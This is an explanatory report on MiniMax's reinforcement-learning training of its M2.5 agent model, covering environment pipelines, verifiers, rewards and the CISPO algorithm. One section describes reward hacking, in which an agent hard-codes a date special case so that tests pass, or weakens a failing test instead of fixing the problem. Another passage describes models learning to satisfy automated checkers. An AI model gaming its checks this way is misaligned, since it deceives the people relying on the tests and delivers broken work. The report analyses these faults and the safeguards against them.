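# How MiniMax trained M2.5 with reinforcement learning across real-world environments, and what the evidence shows

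## What MiniMax released and what it claimed

The Chinese company MiniMax released M2.5, a large language model for agent work, on 12 February 2026. In agent work, such as repairing software or researching a question on the web, a model takes many steps, calling tools and reading their results. M2.5 is an open-weight model, which means that MiniMax offers its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for download, in this case on the hosting site Hugging Face. In its announcement post, MiniMax gave much of the credit for the model's abilities to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts it according to how the attempts score. The company said it had trained M2.5 this way in "hundreds of thousands of complex real-world environments", and that it had trained the model to reason efficiently and break tasks down well.

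MiniMax was founded in December 2021, according to *MiniMax M2 & Agent* (Willison, 2025). It listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, raising US$619 million, and released M2.5 five weeks later. AFP reported in *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026) that the company had 200 million users at the time of the listing and that its flagship application was the video generator Hailuo AI. Most public information about how MiniMax trained M2.5 comes from the company itself, which also sells access to the model.

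### The model and its place in the series

M2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its network for each token (a word or piece of a word). MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), gives the model's size as 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion, about 4 percent, are active for each token. Each of the 62 layers contains 256 small networks, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. The model therefore has the storage capacity of a large network but needs an amount of computation per token closer to that of a small one. This is especially useful in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate every attempt it learns from. In the report on its later model M4, MiniMax put reinforcement learning and evaluation together at 30 to 40 percent of its research and development computing.

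Those size figures describe the original M2. The researcher mlabonne (2026) wrote the day after the release that M2.5 kept the same architecture. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, one small difference is that M2.5 has three modules for predicting several tokens ahead, while the original M2 has one. A server with the right software can use those predictions as drafts to produce text faster. A model can therefore finish a task sooner just because it is served faster, even if it approaches the task in the same way.

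MiniMax built the series around speed and price from the start. In its post on M2, it complained that existing agent products were often expensive or slow, and that a single task could take hours. Two months later, it advertised M2.1 as more concise than M2 in both its answers and reasoning, with notably lower token use. So if M2.5 used fewer tokens than M2.1, that may partly continue an earlier trend.

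The dates below come from MiniMax's list of posts, except the date for M4, which comes from *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (Liu, 2026), a news item from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| Date | Model | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2025 | M2 | First of the series, with open weights |
| 23 December 2025 | M2.1 | Better at programming in many languages; the version with which MiniMax compares M2.5 |
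| 12 February 2026 | M2.5 | The model examined here |
| 18 March 2026 | M2.7 | Took part in running MiniMax's own training experiments |
| 1 June 2026 | M3 | A cheaper attention mechanism, a context of one million tokens, image and video input |
| 3 December 2026 | M4 | 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active per token |

M4 has about twelve times as many parameters as M2.5. MiniMax did not release M4's weights at launch but plans to do so after safety evaluations that it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

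### How an agent fixes a bug

Suppose a user reports that a calendar library's function for counting the days between two dates returns one day too few whenever the range includes 29 February. A language model can only output tokens, so engineers make it an agent by connecting it to a program called a scaffold. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, such as a command that searches the code repository for the function's name. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. Through further tool calls, the model opens the file, changes a line and runs the library's tests, then outputs a message that the job is done. During training, one complete attempt like this is called a rollout, and the record of its steps is a trajectory.

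An environment consists of a task, a workspace and a way to score the result. For a bug fix, these are the bug report, the repository as it stood before the repair with a machine to run the code, and some tests. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* explains that MiniMax scores bug fixes with two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the broken code and must pass after the repair. Tests in the second group already passed before the repair and must keep passing, which catches a repair that breaks something else. The score becomes the reward, the number that training tries to raise. In the simplest case, it is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

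MiniMax sometimes uses "environment" more broadly. In its technical report, the term covers everything outside the model's own output, including the scaffold and any changes the scaffold makes to the conversation history. By that definition, the calendar bug under two different scaffolds could count as two environments, so the company's totals may include the same task more than once.

Engineers can train a model on the calendar bug in two ways. The first is supervised fine-tuning, where they collect successful trajectories and train the model to reproduce them token by token. The model learns whatever habits those trajectories contain, including ones that had nothing to do with their success. MiniMax started with this method to give reinforcement learning a good starting point. It sampled many trajectories, kept those that scored well, cleaned them up and trained the model on them.

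In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from examples to copy. It tries to fix the same bug several times, the environment scores each attempt, and an update makes the tokens in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, earning a reward of 1 each, and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. A simple scheme subtracts that average from each reward, so every token in a passing attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and every token in a failing one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. MiniMax's algorithm is more elaborate, but it also compares each result with a baseline. This kind of training can strengthen a way of working that nobody demonstrated, provided the model happens to produce it often enough for the scores to show its value.

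### Why one reward at the end is hard to learn from

The simple scheme's weakness is that it gives every token in a rollout the same credit, whether or not it helped. If one of the two passing rollouts spends ten tool calls in an unrelated folder before reaching the right file, those calls receive the same +0.75 as the edit that repaired the leap-year rule. If one of the failing rollouts finds and corrects the faulty line but then breaks another test with a careless last change, the update makes the whole rollout less likely, including the steps that found the faulty line. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, which mlabonne illustrates by asking which steps helped when a coding agent takes 50 to solve a bug.

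Averaging over many rollouts separates useful steps from useless ones, but slowly. Suppose that, on one kind of task, reproducing the bug before editing anything raises the chance of success from 25 to 30 percent. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take roughly 640 rollouts with the habit and another 640 without it. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), a post about the company's training system, describes rollouts lasting from seconds to hours, and tasks in which a single outcome depends on thousands of actions within a context of 200,000 tokens. With so little signal per action, successive updates push the model in different directions and training can become unstable.

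A pass-or-fail reward also ignores how long a rollout takes, and this gap bears more directly on M2.5. A rollout that passes in six minutes and one that passes in twenty both earn 1, unless the slower one hits a time limit. Raschka notes that two trajectories can use similar numbers of tokens and still feel very different to a user if one of them makes every tool call in sequence.

To address both gaps, MiniMax added a process reward, which rewards or penalises behaviour during a rollout, and a completion-time reward, which is higher when the rollout takes less wall-clock time.

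### What MiniMax disclosed, and when

Four MiniMax documents carry most of what the public knows about this training, and they differ a good deal in depth.

The release post of 12 February contains MiniMax's claims, environment counts and speed measurements, but describes the method only briefly. MiniMax names its training system, Forge, and its algorithm, CISPO, and describes the process reward and the use of completion time in a sentence each, without formulas. MiniMax also says that most of the tasks and workspaces inside the company have become training environments.

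The Forge post came a day or two later, dated 13 February on the page itself and 14 February in MiniMax's list. It explains how the system connects to many different scaffolds, in what order it trains on finished rollouts, how it avoids repeating computation, and what components make up the reward.

MiniMax's technical report of May 2026 is the fullest source. It describes how the company turned code changes from public GitHub repositories into training tasks, what went into supervised fine-tuning, and how it combined the parts of the reward. But the report covers M2 through M2.7 as one series, and most of its results are for M2.7. It is often unclear whether a method in the report was used for M2.5 or introduced later.

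The December report on M4 covers a different and far larger model, so it is useful mainly as a sign of what MiniMax thought worth keeping. The company kept CISPO and expanded the rest. It ran on the order of a million sandboxes, the isolated machines in which agents work, and used 20 percent as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. MiniMax engineer Olive Song said on a podcast, according to mlabonne, that training M2.5 took about two months, which is the closest available figure for the whole effort.

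### The two claims

MiniMax's release post describes M2.5 as trained to "reason efficiently and decompose tasks optimally", and says its reinforcement learning setup "incentivizes" the model to do both. The post also reports that M2.5 completed a benchmark of real software bugs 37 percent faster than M2.1.

People can check the efficiency claim. An efficient model reaches the same result with fewer tokens, fewer rounds of tool calls or less time, but improving one of these doesn't always improve the others. An agent that opens three files of the calendar library at once waits less than one that opens them in turn, but may use just as many tokens. MiniMax lists three things that determine how long a task takes: how well the model breaks it down, how many tokens it uses and how fast the servers produce them. Server speed is separate from the model's reasoning, and MiniMax sold two versions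 of M2.5 that it called equally capable, one of which ran twice as fast as the other.

"Optimally" is harder to interpret, because MiniMax's post doesn't define an optimum and it isn't obvious what the best way to divide up a bug fix would be. It is fairer to test the weaker claim that M2.5 breaks tasks down better than M2.1 did, in a way that improves the result or shortens the work.

The claim covers two different behaviours, planning before acting and dividing a job into parts that can run at the same time. A model could easily do one without the other. MiniMax reports that M2.5 developed a "Spec-writing tendency", meaning that it lays out a project's features, structure and interface before writing code. MiniMax says only that this habit "emerged during training", so it could have come from reward or from imitation, since supervised fine-tuning is training too.

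Three questions follow, and they need different evidence. Take the agent that opens three files at once.

- **What did MiniMax do?** Did it in fact reward rollouts for finishing early, and how heavily? Only the company's documents can answer this.
- **Does M2.5 behave as claimed?** Does it open files together more often than M2.1, and finish sooner as a result? Measurements can answer this, and because the weights are public, people outside MiniMax can make their own.
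- **Did the training cause the behaviour?** Would M2.5 have opened the files one by one without the reward for speed?

The question of cause is the hardest of the three to answer. MiniMax added new kinds of training tasks between releases, so comparing M2.1 with M2.5 can show that behaviour changed but not why. Finding the reason requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. Here, that would mean training the same starting model on the same tasks, once with the completion-time reward and once without it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports ablations of the model's architecture and of keeping its earlier reasoning in its context, but none of the rewards.

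## What the training environments are

### What the headline number counts

In two posts published a day or two apart, MiniMax gave three different counts of M2.5's training environments. The headline figure in the release post is "hundreds of thousands", and MiniMax said it built these environments from its own company's tasks and workspaces. For programming, it gave a figure of more than 200,000 and listed 13 languages, including Python, Java, Lua and Dart. In the Forge post, MiniMax wrote that its training system had worked with more than 100,000 "agent scaffolds and environments", counted together, while M2.5 was being built. It also reported hundreds of scaffold types and thousands of tool-call formats.

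The May 2026 technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, repeats the figures for scaffolds and tool formats but gives no count of environments. MiniMax's later figure of about a million sandboxes for M4 isn't a count of environments either, because a sandbox is a machine, and eight attempts at one task can occupy eight sandboxes.

The three counts don't contradict each other, since "more than 100,000" is also true of 300,000. The Forge figure could cover only the environments used in reinforcement learning, if MiniMax used some of the 200,000 programming environments only to collect examples for supervised fine-tuning, but this fits poorly with the release post, which ties "hundreds of thousands" to reinforcement learning specifically. If MiniMax counted each task once per scaffold, 500 tasks under 200 scaffolds would make 100,000. Nothing suggests that the number of tasks was anywhere near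 that low, but the published figure doesn't rule it out.

The release post and the technical report also differ on a more important point, which is where the environments came from. The release post says they came from the company's own work. The technical report describes tasks that MiniMax built from public GitHub code, Stack Overflow questions, lists of occupations and seed spreadsheets, but no method for turning internal work into environments. The closest it comes is a set of templates for application building, which MiniMax's engineers based on their production experience. Perhaps MiniMax used "tasks and workspaces" loosely in the release post, to include datasets that employees had built. Either way, it has published a detailed account of the environments made from outside material and almost nothing about environments made from its own work.

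The headline number of 200,000 is at least feasible. MiniMax reported processing on the order of millions of samples a day, and the technical report counts each step of a rollout as one sample. Suppose the system handled 4 million samples a day, with 50 steps per rollout and eight rollouts per task. It would then complete 4,000,000 ÷ (50 × 8) = 10,000 tasks a day, or 200,000 tasks in 20 days. Training took about two months, which would have been enough time for roughly three passes over all the tasks.

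### From a pull request to an environment

MiniMax describes its software tasks in the most detail. It makes them from pull requests, which are code changes that developers submit for a project's maintainers to accept. A good pull request comes with tests, the changed lines and an explanation of the problem, which together are most of what an environment needs. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes six stages for turning a pull request into an environment. The calendar bug, with some invented details, can illustrate them.

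Say the calendar library is a Java project with 140 tests. A developer fixes the leap-year error in a pull request that changes one line and adds two tests. The repository is public and has a permissive licence, so MiniMax's crawler collects the pull request and its linked bug report. A rule-based filter then keeps the pull request because the maintainers merged it and it includes relevant tests.

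To get the code running, an agent writes a build script for a Docker container, which packages the code with the software it depends on so that every rollout can start from an identical machine. The first attempt fails because the library needs an older version of Java. After the agent changes the version, the code compiles, but the command for running the tests is wrong. The third attempt works. MiniMax found this step less reliable outside Python, since projects in Java, Go, Rust or C++ need the right combination of compiler, build tool and dependencies. It gave the agent expert knowledge about building such projects and let it keep revising its scripts in response to errors.

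A tagging step labels the pull request as a bug fix, and the label determines how the environment scores attempts. For a bug fix, the pipeline compares test results on the old code with results on the developer's corrected version. The two new tests fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code, 137 existing tests pass on both, and three fail on both because they need an internet connection. The environment therefore has two fail-to-pass tests and 137 pass-to-pass tests, and it ignores the other three. MiniMax considers the task valid because the developer's own fix passes both groups.

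For a new feature, MiniMax checks that the developer's version passes the newly added tests. Comparing results before and after the change may not work, because these tests often call functions that don't exist in the old code. If a change only makes the program faster, every test may pass both before and after, so the pipeline looks for tests that show a stable and significant difference in performance.

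Next, a language model compares the bug report with the tests. Suppose one of the new tests also requires an error when the end date comes before the start date, which the bug report doesn't mention. An agent could correct the leap-year rule and still fail. The model adds the missing requirement to the task description.

In the last stage, MiniMax makes variants of the task:

- **Bug injection** adds another error to the code, such as giving April 31 days.
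- **Commit merging** joins neighbouring changes into a longer job. The leap-year fix might be combined with the library's next pull request, which adds a function for counting weeks.
- **Test writing** reverses the task. The agent has to write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code.
- **Code review** asks the agent to find defects in a change without running anything. A second language model checks its findings, so MiniMax calls these tasks only "approximately verifiable".

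One pull request has now produced five tasks. At that rate, 40,000 pull requests would yield 200,000 environments, but MiniMax doesn't publish the real ratio. Five variants of one bug offer less variety than five unrelated bugs, because they share a codebase and much of what an agent has to understand about it.

The original pull requests fit the phrase "real-world" better than anything else in the technical report, because each is a change that somebody needed and a developer made. They are still a selected sample of software work, limited to changes that maintainers accepted, that came with tests, and that belong to projects an agent managed to build. This excludes, for example, vague complaints that nobody turned into a test.

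### Building whole applications

When the task is to build an application from scratch, there is no earlier repair to compare with and no existing tests. MiniMax's engineers write templates that specify things like the programming frameworks and a realistic use. A language model combines each template with randomly chosen details to produce many concrete requests. MiniMax then removes near-duplicates and uses another model to reject requests that are unclear, infeasible or based on tools that don't work together.

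One such request might be for a web application that lets a small clinic book appointments. After the coding agent builds it, a second agent tests it, a method MiniMax calls Agent-as-a-Verifier. The verifier first checks whether the application runs, and rejects the attempt immediately if a dependency won't install, the build fails or the page loads with JavaScript errors. Otherwise, it uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to press the buttons, fill in the forms and book an appointment from start to finish. It also judges the application's appearance, including the layout and colours. The verifier marks each criterion as a pass or a fail, with evidence attached. The score is the pass rate, so an application that meets 17 of 20 criteria would get 0.85.

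This catches faults that are easy to miss when reading code, such as a booking button that does nothing. The verifier is less dependable at judging looks, and MiniMax doesn't report how often it agrees with human testers. The company's own benchmark for application building, VIBE-Pro, also uses an automated agent to check interaction and visual quality. The model's score on it could therefore rise if training taught the model to satisfy automated checkers in ways that people don't care about.

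### Terminal tasks from Stack Overflow

Terminal-Gym is MiniMax's pipeline for tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a system or processing files. It starts from the complete archive of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. MiniMax discards questions with low scores, no accepted answer or very long text. From the rest, it keeps questions about terminal work that an agent can do in a Linux container and that a program can check.

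Suppose someone asked how to remove repeated lines from a large file without reordering the rest. A rewriting step turns the question into a task with a named file, the necessary tools and the expected output. MiniMax grades the rewritten tasks in four tiers and keeps the top two. An agent then writes a container configuration and a test script. If the test doesn't work, the agent gets a diagnosis and tries again, up to a limit.

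The instructions at this point may reveal too much, for instance by naming the command to use, so MiniMax produces versions with fewer hints. The agent might be told in an early version to use the program awk on a particular file, and in a later one only that the visitor log contains repeats and needs a clean copy. A language model writes one set of tests that must work for all versions, so the tests can't depend on the agent using awk. Finally, MiniMax removes tasks that are too simple and favours versions that models often fail without practice.

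Terminal tasks are therefore real in a weaker sense than the pull requests. A person had the problem, but software generated the machine, the instructions and the tests.

### Search, office, spreadsheet and slide tasks

MiniMax groups its remaining agent tasks under the name "cowork". They use different kinds of checks, depending on what the agent has to produce.

For **search**, MiniMax starts with a question and repeatedly rewrites it, hiding the names it relies on, until it separates strong agents from weak ones. "When did the designer of this bridge die?" might become a question about the designer of a bridge in a city known only by a festival it once hosted. Few people would ask such a question, but the agent looks for the answer on the open web, so the environment is real. Each task specifies the evidence required, and MiniMax accepts an answer only if the agent retrieved that evidence,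 so a correct answer from memory doesn't count. For broader research reports with no single right answer, a language model scores accuracy, transparency, treatment of uncertainty and disclosure of risks.

**Office tasks** start from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. MiniMax selects usable GDPval tasks and adds a much larger set of its own. It takes occupations from public databases, divides them by industry and region, and generates tasks with supporting documents and several versions of the request. MiniMax describes the workspaces as "real", which here seems to mean that the files exist and the agent can work with them. The files were generated by the pipeline and had never been used in a job. MiniMax scores the finished work against a rubric that covers good and bad behaviour, critical errors, regional fit and depth of reasoning, and it also removes attempts with invented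 data or references.

MiniMax's use of GDPval affects how much its later office scores can show. According to the technical report, MiniMax applies the same acceptance rules to the GDPval tasks and the generated ones, which implies that the training data included attempts at both. MiniMax also evaluates its models on GDPval. For M2.5, it reported a 59.0 percent average win rate over other models on GDPval-MM, an internal test based on the same public set. The company doesn't say whether it kept the tasks it trained on out of the evaluation, or whether this part of the pipeline existed when it trained M2.5.

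To create financial questions, MiniMax runs real financial tools, records what they return and then writes questions that those records answer, so every question has a known answer. Spreadsheet tasks are made in a similar way. For example, an agent might open a sales workbook, select the third quarter and add up sales by region, ending with 48,200 for the north. The pipeline uses that result as the answer and then writes the question. To score an attempt, a separate program recalculates the formulas and compares the cells with the correct workbook, which is about as reliable as a software test. Tasks that allow several valid results, such as rebuilding a workbook from a loosely structured document, are scored with a rubric or by a judging agent instead.

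In **slide tasks**, the agent either creates a presentation from a source document or edits an existing one. The source documents and existing presentations are real, but the instructions are generated. MiniMax checks that the file was produced without errors and that its layout follows simple rules. An agent judges whether the file does what was asked, and a visual scorer rates a picture of the finished slides.

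MiniMax said in the release post that senior outside professionals in finance, law and the social sciences helped define requirements and standards and contributed directly to the data. It didn't say in the post how many tasks they wrote.

### Which tasks belong to reinforcement learning

Any of these pipelines could serve both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since a score can either select examples for the model to copy or act as a reward. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes the pipelines together as sources of post-training data. It names only broad domains for each method: chat, reasoning, code and cowork for supervised fine-tuning, and reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks for reinforcement learning. The table shows how closely MiniMax ties each kind of task to reinforcement learning.

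| Task | What comes from the real world | Main check | Link to reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software changes | Problem, code and usually the tests | Running tests | Strong: coding is a named domain, and the tests supply a "verifiable reward" |
| Whole applications | Engineers' knowledge, in templates | Agent that operates the application | Partial: the score selects examples, and MiniMax calls it a foundation for later reinforcement learning |
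| Terminal work | The original question | Tests from a language model | Unclear: MiniMax calls it a training framework without naming the method |
| Search | The web | Retrieved evidence, or a judging model | Strong for search in general, but not for this particular set of tasks |
| Office work | Occupations and some benchmark tasks | Rubric | Unclear: MiniMax describes only the selection of examples |
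| Finance and spreadsheets | Financial tools | Matching values, or a judging model | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Slides | Source documents and presentations | Rules, an agent and a visual scorer | Unclear, for the same reason |

In the Forge post, MiniMax says it built the management of long search histories into M2.5's reinforcement learning, which links search to that training. For all the cowork tasks, the technical report describes collecting trajectories from stronger "teacher" models, which suggests that M2.5 learned them by imitation. The "agent" domain in reinforcement learning may well include the same tasks, but MiniMax doesn't say so.

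At least some of the training data described in the technical report came too late for M2.5. The report attributes M2.7's gain over M2.5 on a benchmark of building whole repositories, from 26.6 to 39.8, to new full-stack repository data. The safest conclusion is that M2.5's reinforcement learning included many software tasks scored by tests, along with search tasks. The share of other tasks is unknown.

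This limits how well the headline number supports the two claimed effects. If MiniMax used a spreadsheet task only to select examples, the task could teach M2.5 to copy an efficient way of working, but it couldn't reward the model for finding one. Even an exact count wouldn't show that the number of environments caused the effects, because that would take experiments that vary the number.

### How a faulty test teaches the wrong thing

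Reinforcement learning trains a model to score higher on a test, so the model learns whatever the test rewards, even when the test's author intended something else. A test can be too loose or too strict.

Suppose both new tests for the calendar library use dates in 2024. An agent could correct the leap-year rule, or it could take a shortcut and add a line that gives one extra day whenever the range includes 29 February 2024. Both versions pass. Suppose two of eight rollouts correct the rule, one uses the shortcut and five fail. The average reward is 3/8 = 0.375. Under the simple scheme from the previous section, the shortcut gets a weight of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, the same as each real repair, so the update makes all three rollouts more likely. If the same kind of shortcut works in many environments, the model can learn to look for what the tests check rather than for the cause of the bug.

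A reward for finishing early could make this worse. Adding a special case for one date probably takes less time than working out why the rule is wrong, so the shortcut could earn the highest reward among rollouts that pass the tests. Whether M2.5's faster work is also better therefore depends partly on the quality of the tests.

A test that is too strict causes the opposite problem, training the model away from correct work. Suppose three of eight rollouts repair the library correctly, but the test requires an exact error message that only one of the three happens to produce. The average reward is now 0.125. The matching repair gets +0.875, while the other two correct repairs get −0.125, the same as the five real failures.

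MiniMax's validity check for bug fixes covers only part of this. Running the developer's fix shows that the tests accept one correct solution, but not that they reject wrong solutions or accept other correct ones. Comparing the description with the tests helps with hidden requirements, such as the missing rule about reversed dates, but a model could easily overlook that both tests use the same year.

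Terminal-Gym has additional risks. The same agent writes the machine's configuration and the first test, so when a test fails, the agent might weaken the test instead of repairing the machine. Removing hints can also cause correct work to fail if the instructions no longer name the output file but the test still expects it in one place. MiniMax's shared tests and its requirement that every version keep the same meaning are sensible precautions against this, but the company doesn't publish an error rate.

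Choosing difficult tasks can also raise the share of faulty ones. If 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks were impossible because of a broken test, keeping the 200 with the lowest success rates would increase that share from 5 to 25 percent, since all 50 would be kept. An impossible task wastes computing but does little direct harm under the simple scheme, because every rollout earns 0 and so every weight is 0. Tasks that occasionally reward a lucky guess or a trick are more harmful. Requiring at least one genuine success would remove the impossible tasks. MiniMax considers how often a reference solver passes each task but doesn't state a minimum.

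The judging models used for office work and slides can make both kinds of mistake, and their standards are harder to inspect than a test script. MiniMax more closely examined its verifiers for mathematics and other reasoning problems. It looked for unusual cases that the verifiers handled wrongly and compared several models' results to find errors in the answer key.

### The checks MiniMax described for M4

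By the time of M4, MiniMax had a separate process for catching these faults. According to *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, a December 2026 article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), the M4 technical report describes MSynth, a system for producing training tasks. MSynth divides each task into a query, a world and a verifier. For the calendar bug, the query would be the request to fix the day count, the world would be the container with the repository, and the verifier would be the tests.

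Each new task then goes through an automatic process called Mill, which has three roles. The author builds the task, the solver attempts it independently, and the reviewer examines the result. According to the article, Mill is meant to screen out checks that are too loose, verifiers that reject valid solutions, and loopholes in the tests that let a model earn a reward without doing the work.

The independent solver can reveal faulty tests that the earlier check on bug fixes can miss. If the solver repairs the calendar library in a different way from the original developer and the tests reject it, the reviewer can see that the tests are too strict. If the solver passes by adding a special case for 2024, the reviewer can see that they are too loose. This works only when the solver happens to find the problem and the reviewer recognises it. If both roles use similar models, they could miss the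 same problems.

MiniMax had already worked on the problem of loose checking in mathematics. *MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026) describes a proof verifier for the intervening model, M3. The company designed the verifier to have a low false-positive rate, so that it would rarely accept a wrong proof.

The sources of tasks also changed. 雷峰网 reports that MiniMax looked for tasks in real use, wrote new ones to target the model's weaknesses, extracted failure patterns from live agents' records and, with authorisation, restored workspace snapshots. Those snapshots are the closest match in any published description to the "tasks and workspaces" that MiniMax mentioned in February. But MiniMax used them to train M4, and the article doesn't say that M2.5 was trained on anything similar.

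It also does not give the share of tasks that Mill rejected. That share would be a first indication of how often MiniMax's generated environments are faulty, and therefore how far to trust the tests behind M2.5.

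## The learning algorithm and the rewards

Once an environment has scored a rollout, a training program uses the score to update the model's parameters. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* contains MiniMax's fullest account of this step. The completion-time reward is most relevant to the claim that M2.5 reasons efficiently, but its effect depends on how the algorithm assigns credit and what else the model is rewarded for.

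### Where the model ends and the environment begins

In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the next action in a given situation. MiniMax treats the language model as the policy and uses "environment" broadly to mean everything outside the model's output.

Take the twelfth model call in a rollout on the calendar bug. The state is everything in the model's context at that moment: the bug report, the list of tools and as much of the first eleven steps as the scaffold has kept. The action is the whole output of that one call, perhaps a paragraph of reasoning followed by a command to run the tests. The observation is the test results. The scaffold then builds the next state from all of these:

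$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{trans}}(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $s_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ are the state, action and observation at step $t$, and $f_{\text{trans}}$ is whatever the scaffold does with them. The scaffold might add the test results to the end of the conversation, delete the oldest messages or replace the whole history with a summary.

Each pair of state and action is a separate training sample, which helps when a scaffold rewrites the history. Suppose the scaffold replaces the first 30 steps of a 50-step rollout with a short summary. If the training program joined all 50 steps into one text, it would train the model on the later steps with a context the model didn't have when it produced them. With separate samples, the context for step 31 contains the summary, as it did during the rollout.

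The credit for each sample still depends on the whole rollout. If the tests pass after call 50, the search in call 3 that found the right file also gets credit.

An action can also include a request to trim the context, or a message to a sub-agent that handles part of the task. Training can therefore make delegation more or less likely, like any other output. This formal model doesn't favour dividing a task up, so any such preference has to come from the rewards.

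### Reusing rollouts after the model has changed

The simple scheme from the first section is a basic form of REINFORCE. It weights each token by its advantage, which is the rollout's reward minus a baseline, and it assumes the current model generated the rollouts.

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so companies often make several updates from one batch. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper on an earlier reasoning model, reports 16 rounds of updates per batch. The first round changes the model, so the remaining rounds use rollouts from an older version.

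The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the older copy. Suppose the older copy gave a token a probability of 0.5 percent and the updated model gives it 2 percent. In 1,000 attempts from the same point, the older copy would produce the token about 5 times and the updated model about 20 times. The training program therefore multiplies the contribution of each occurrence in the old batch by 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4.

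Large ratios are risky, because a single token with a ratio of 50 would count as much as 50 ordinary ones. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, a widely used algorithm from 2017, limits this risk by scoring each token as

$$\min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $r$ is the ratio, $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ sets how far the ratio may move from 1. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. A later variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, keeps this rule but calculates the advantage by comparing several rollouts of the same task.

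MiniMax introduced its own algorithm, CISPO (Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization), with M1 and kept it for M2.5. *ARLArena* (2026), a study of how to keep agent training stable, compares the formulas for GRPO and CISPO. Both use the same ratio but clip it in different places.

### The CISPO objective

In a more compact notation than MiniMax's own, the quantity that training tries to raise for the M2 series is

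$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\operatorname{sg}(w_{i,t})\,\hat A_{i,t}\,\log\pi_{i,t}\right]$$

with the capped ratio

$$w_{i,t}=\min\left(\frac{\pi_{i,t}}{\pi^{\text{old}}_{i,t}},\ 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\right)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ | The model's current parameters |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | An average over tasks from the training set and the rollouts that an older copy of the model generated for them |
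| $G$ | The number of rollouts for each task |
| $L_i$, $N$ | The length in tokens of the model's output in rollout $i$, and the total for all $G$ rollouts |
| $\pi_{i,t}$, $\pi^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$ | The probability that the current model, or the older copy, gives to token number $t$ of rollout $i$ after the preceding text |
| $w_{i,t}$ | The ratio of new to old probability, with a cap |
| $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ | How far above 1 the cap lies |
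| $\operatorname{sg}$ | Stop-gradient: the program treats the number in brackets as fixed when it works out the update |
| $\hat A_{i,t}$ | The advantage of the token |

The program multiplies the log-probability of every token in the $G$ rollouts by the token's advantage and capped ratio, then averages the results. MiniMax's own formula also gives the ratio a lower limit of 0, which has no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative.

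Because the average runs over tokens rather than rollouts, a rollout of 40,000 tokens has four times the influence of one with 10,000. This caused problems when MiniMax trained *MiniMax-M1*. As MiniMax allowed longer outputs, failed attempts lengthened faster than successful ones, and their large negative updates turned the ends of long outputs into garbled text. MiniMax responded by partly averaging over rollouts, lowering the cap and stopping repetitive outputs early. The formula for the M2 series contains only the average over tokens.

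### One token under PPO and under CISPO

Suppose that, in a rollout on the calendar bug, the model is about to take the shortcut of adding a special case for 29 February 2024. It then outputs "Wait", works out what would happen in 2028, and repairs the leap-year rule. The older copy gave "Wait" a probability of 0.5 percent at that point. After a few updates the probability is 2 percent, so the ratio is 4. Two of the eight rollouts passed, including this one, so its advantage is +0.75.

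With a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.2, PPO scores the token as min(4 × 0.75, 1.2 × 0.75) = min(3, 0.9) = 0.9. A slightly higher or lower probability for "Wait" would still give 0.9, so the score's gradient is zero and the token contributes nothing to the update.

MiniMax doesn't publish its cap for the M2 series, so this example uses a cap of 2. CISPO scores the token as 2 × 0.75 × log(probability). This score still rises with the probability, so the update makes "Wait" more likely, with a strength of 1.5 instead of the 3 it would have without a cap.

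PPO also clips the ratio, as Xu (2025) notes in a walk-through of CISPO, but the two methods differentiate different expressions. PPO differentiates an expression that includes the clipped ratio, so a clipped token becomes a constant, which has no gradient. CISPO differentiates only the log-probability and uses the ratio as a fixed multiplier. When the ratio is within PPO's limits, both methods give a token the same weight.

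The table shows the weight that each method gives a token before multiplying by its advantage, with the same limits as above.

| Ratio | Advantage | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Positive | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Negative | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Negative | 0 | 0.5 |

CISPO can also be stricter than PPO. When a token in a bad rollout has become four times as likely, PPO pushes it down with the full weight of 4, while CISPO caps the weight.

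### Why rare words may matter

PPO's upper limit mostly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 90 percent cannot reach a ratio of 1.2, because raising it to 100 percent gives a ratio of only 1.11. A token at 0.5 percent passes the limit once it rises above 0.6 percent. If PPO lets that token's probability grow by about 20 percent per batch, the token needs 13 batches to go from 0.5 to 5 percent.

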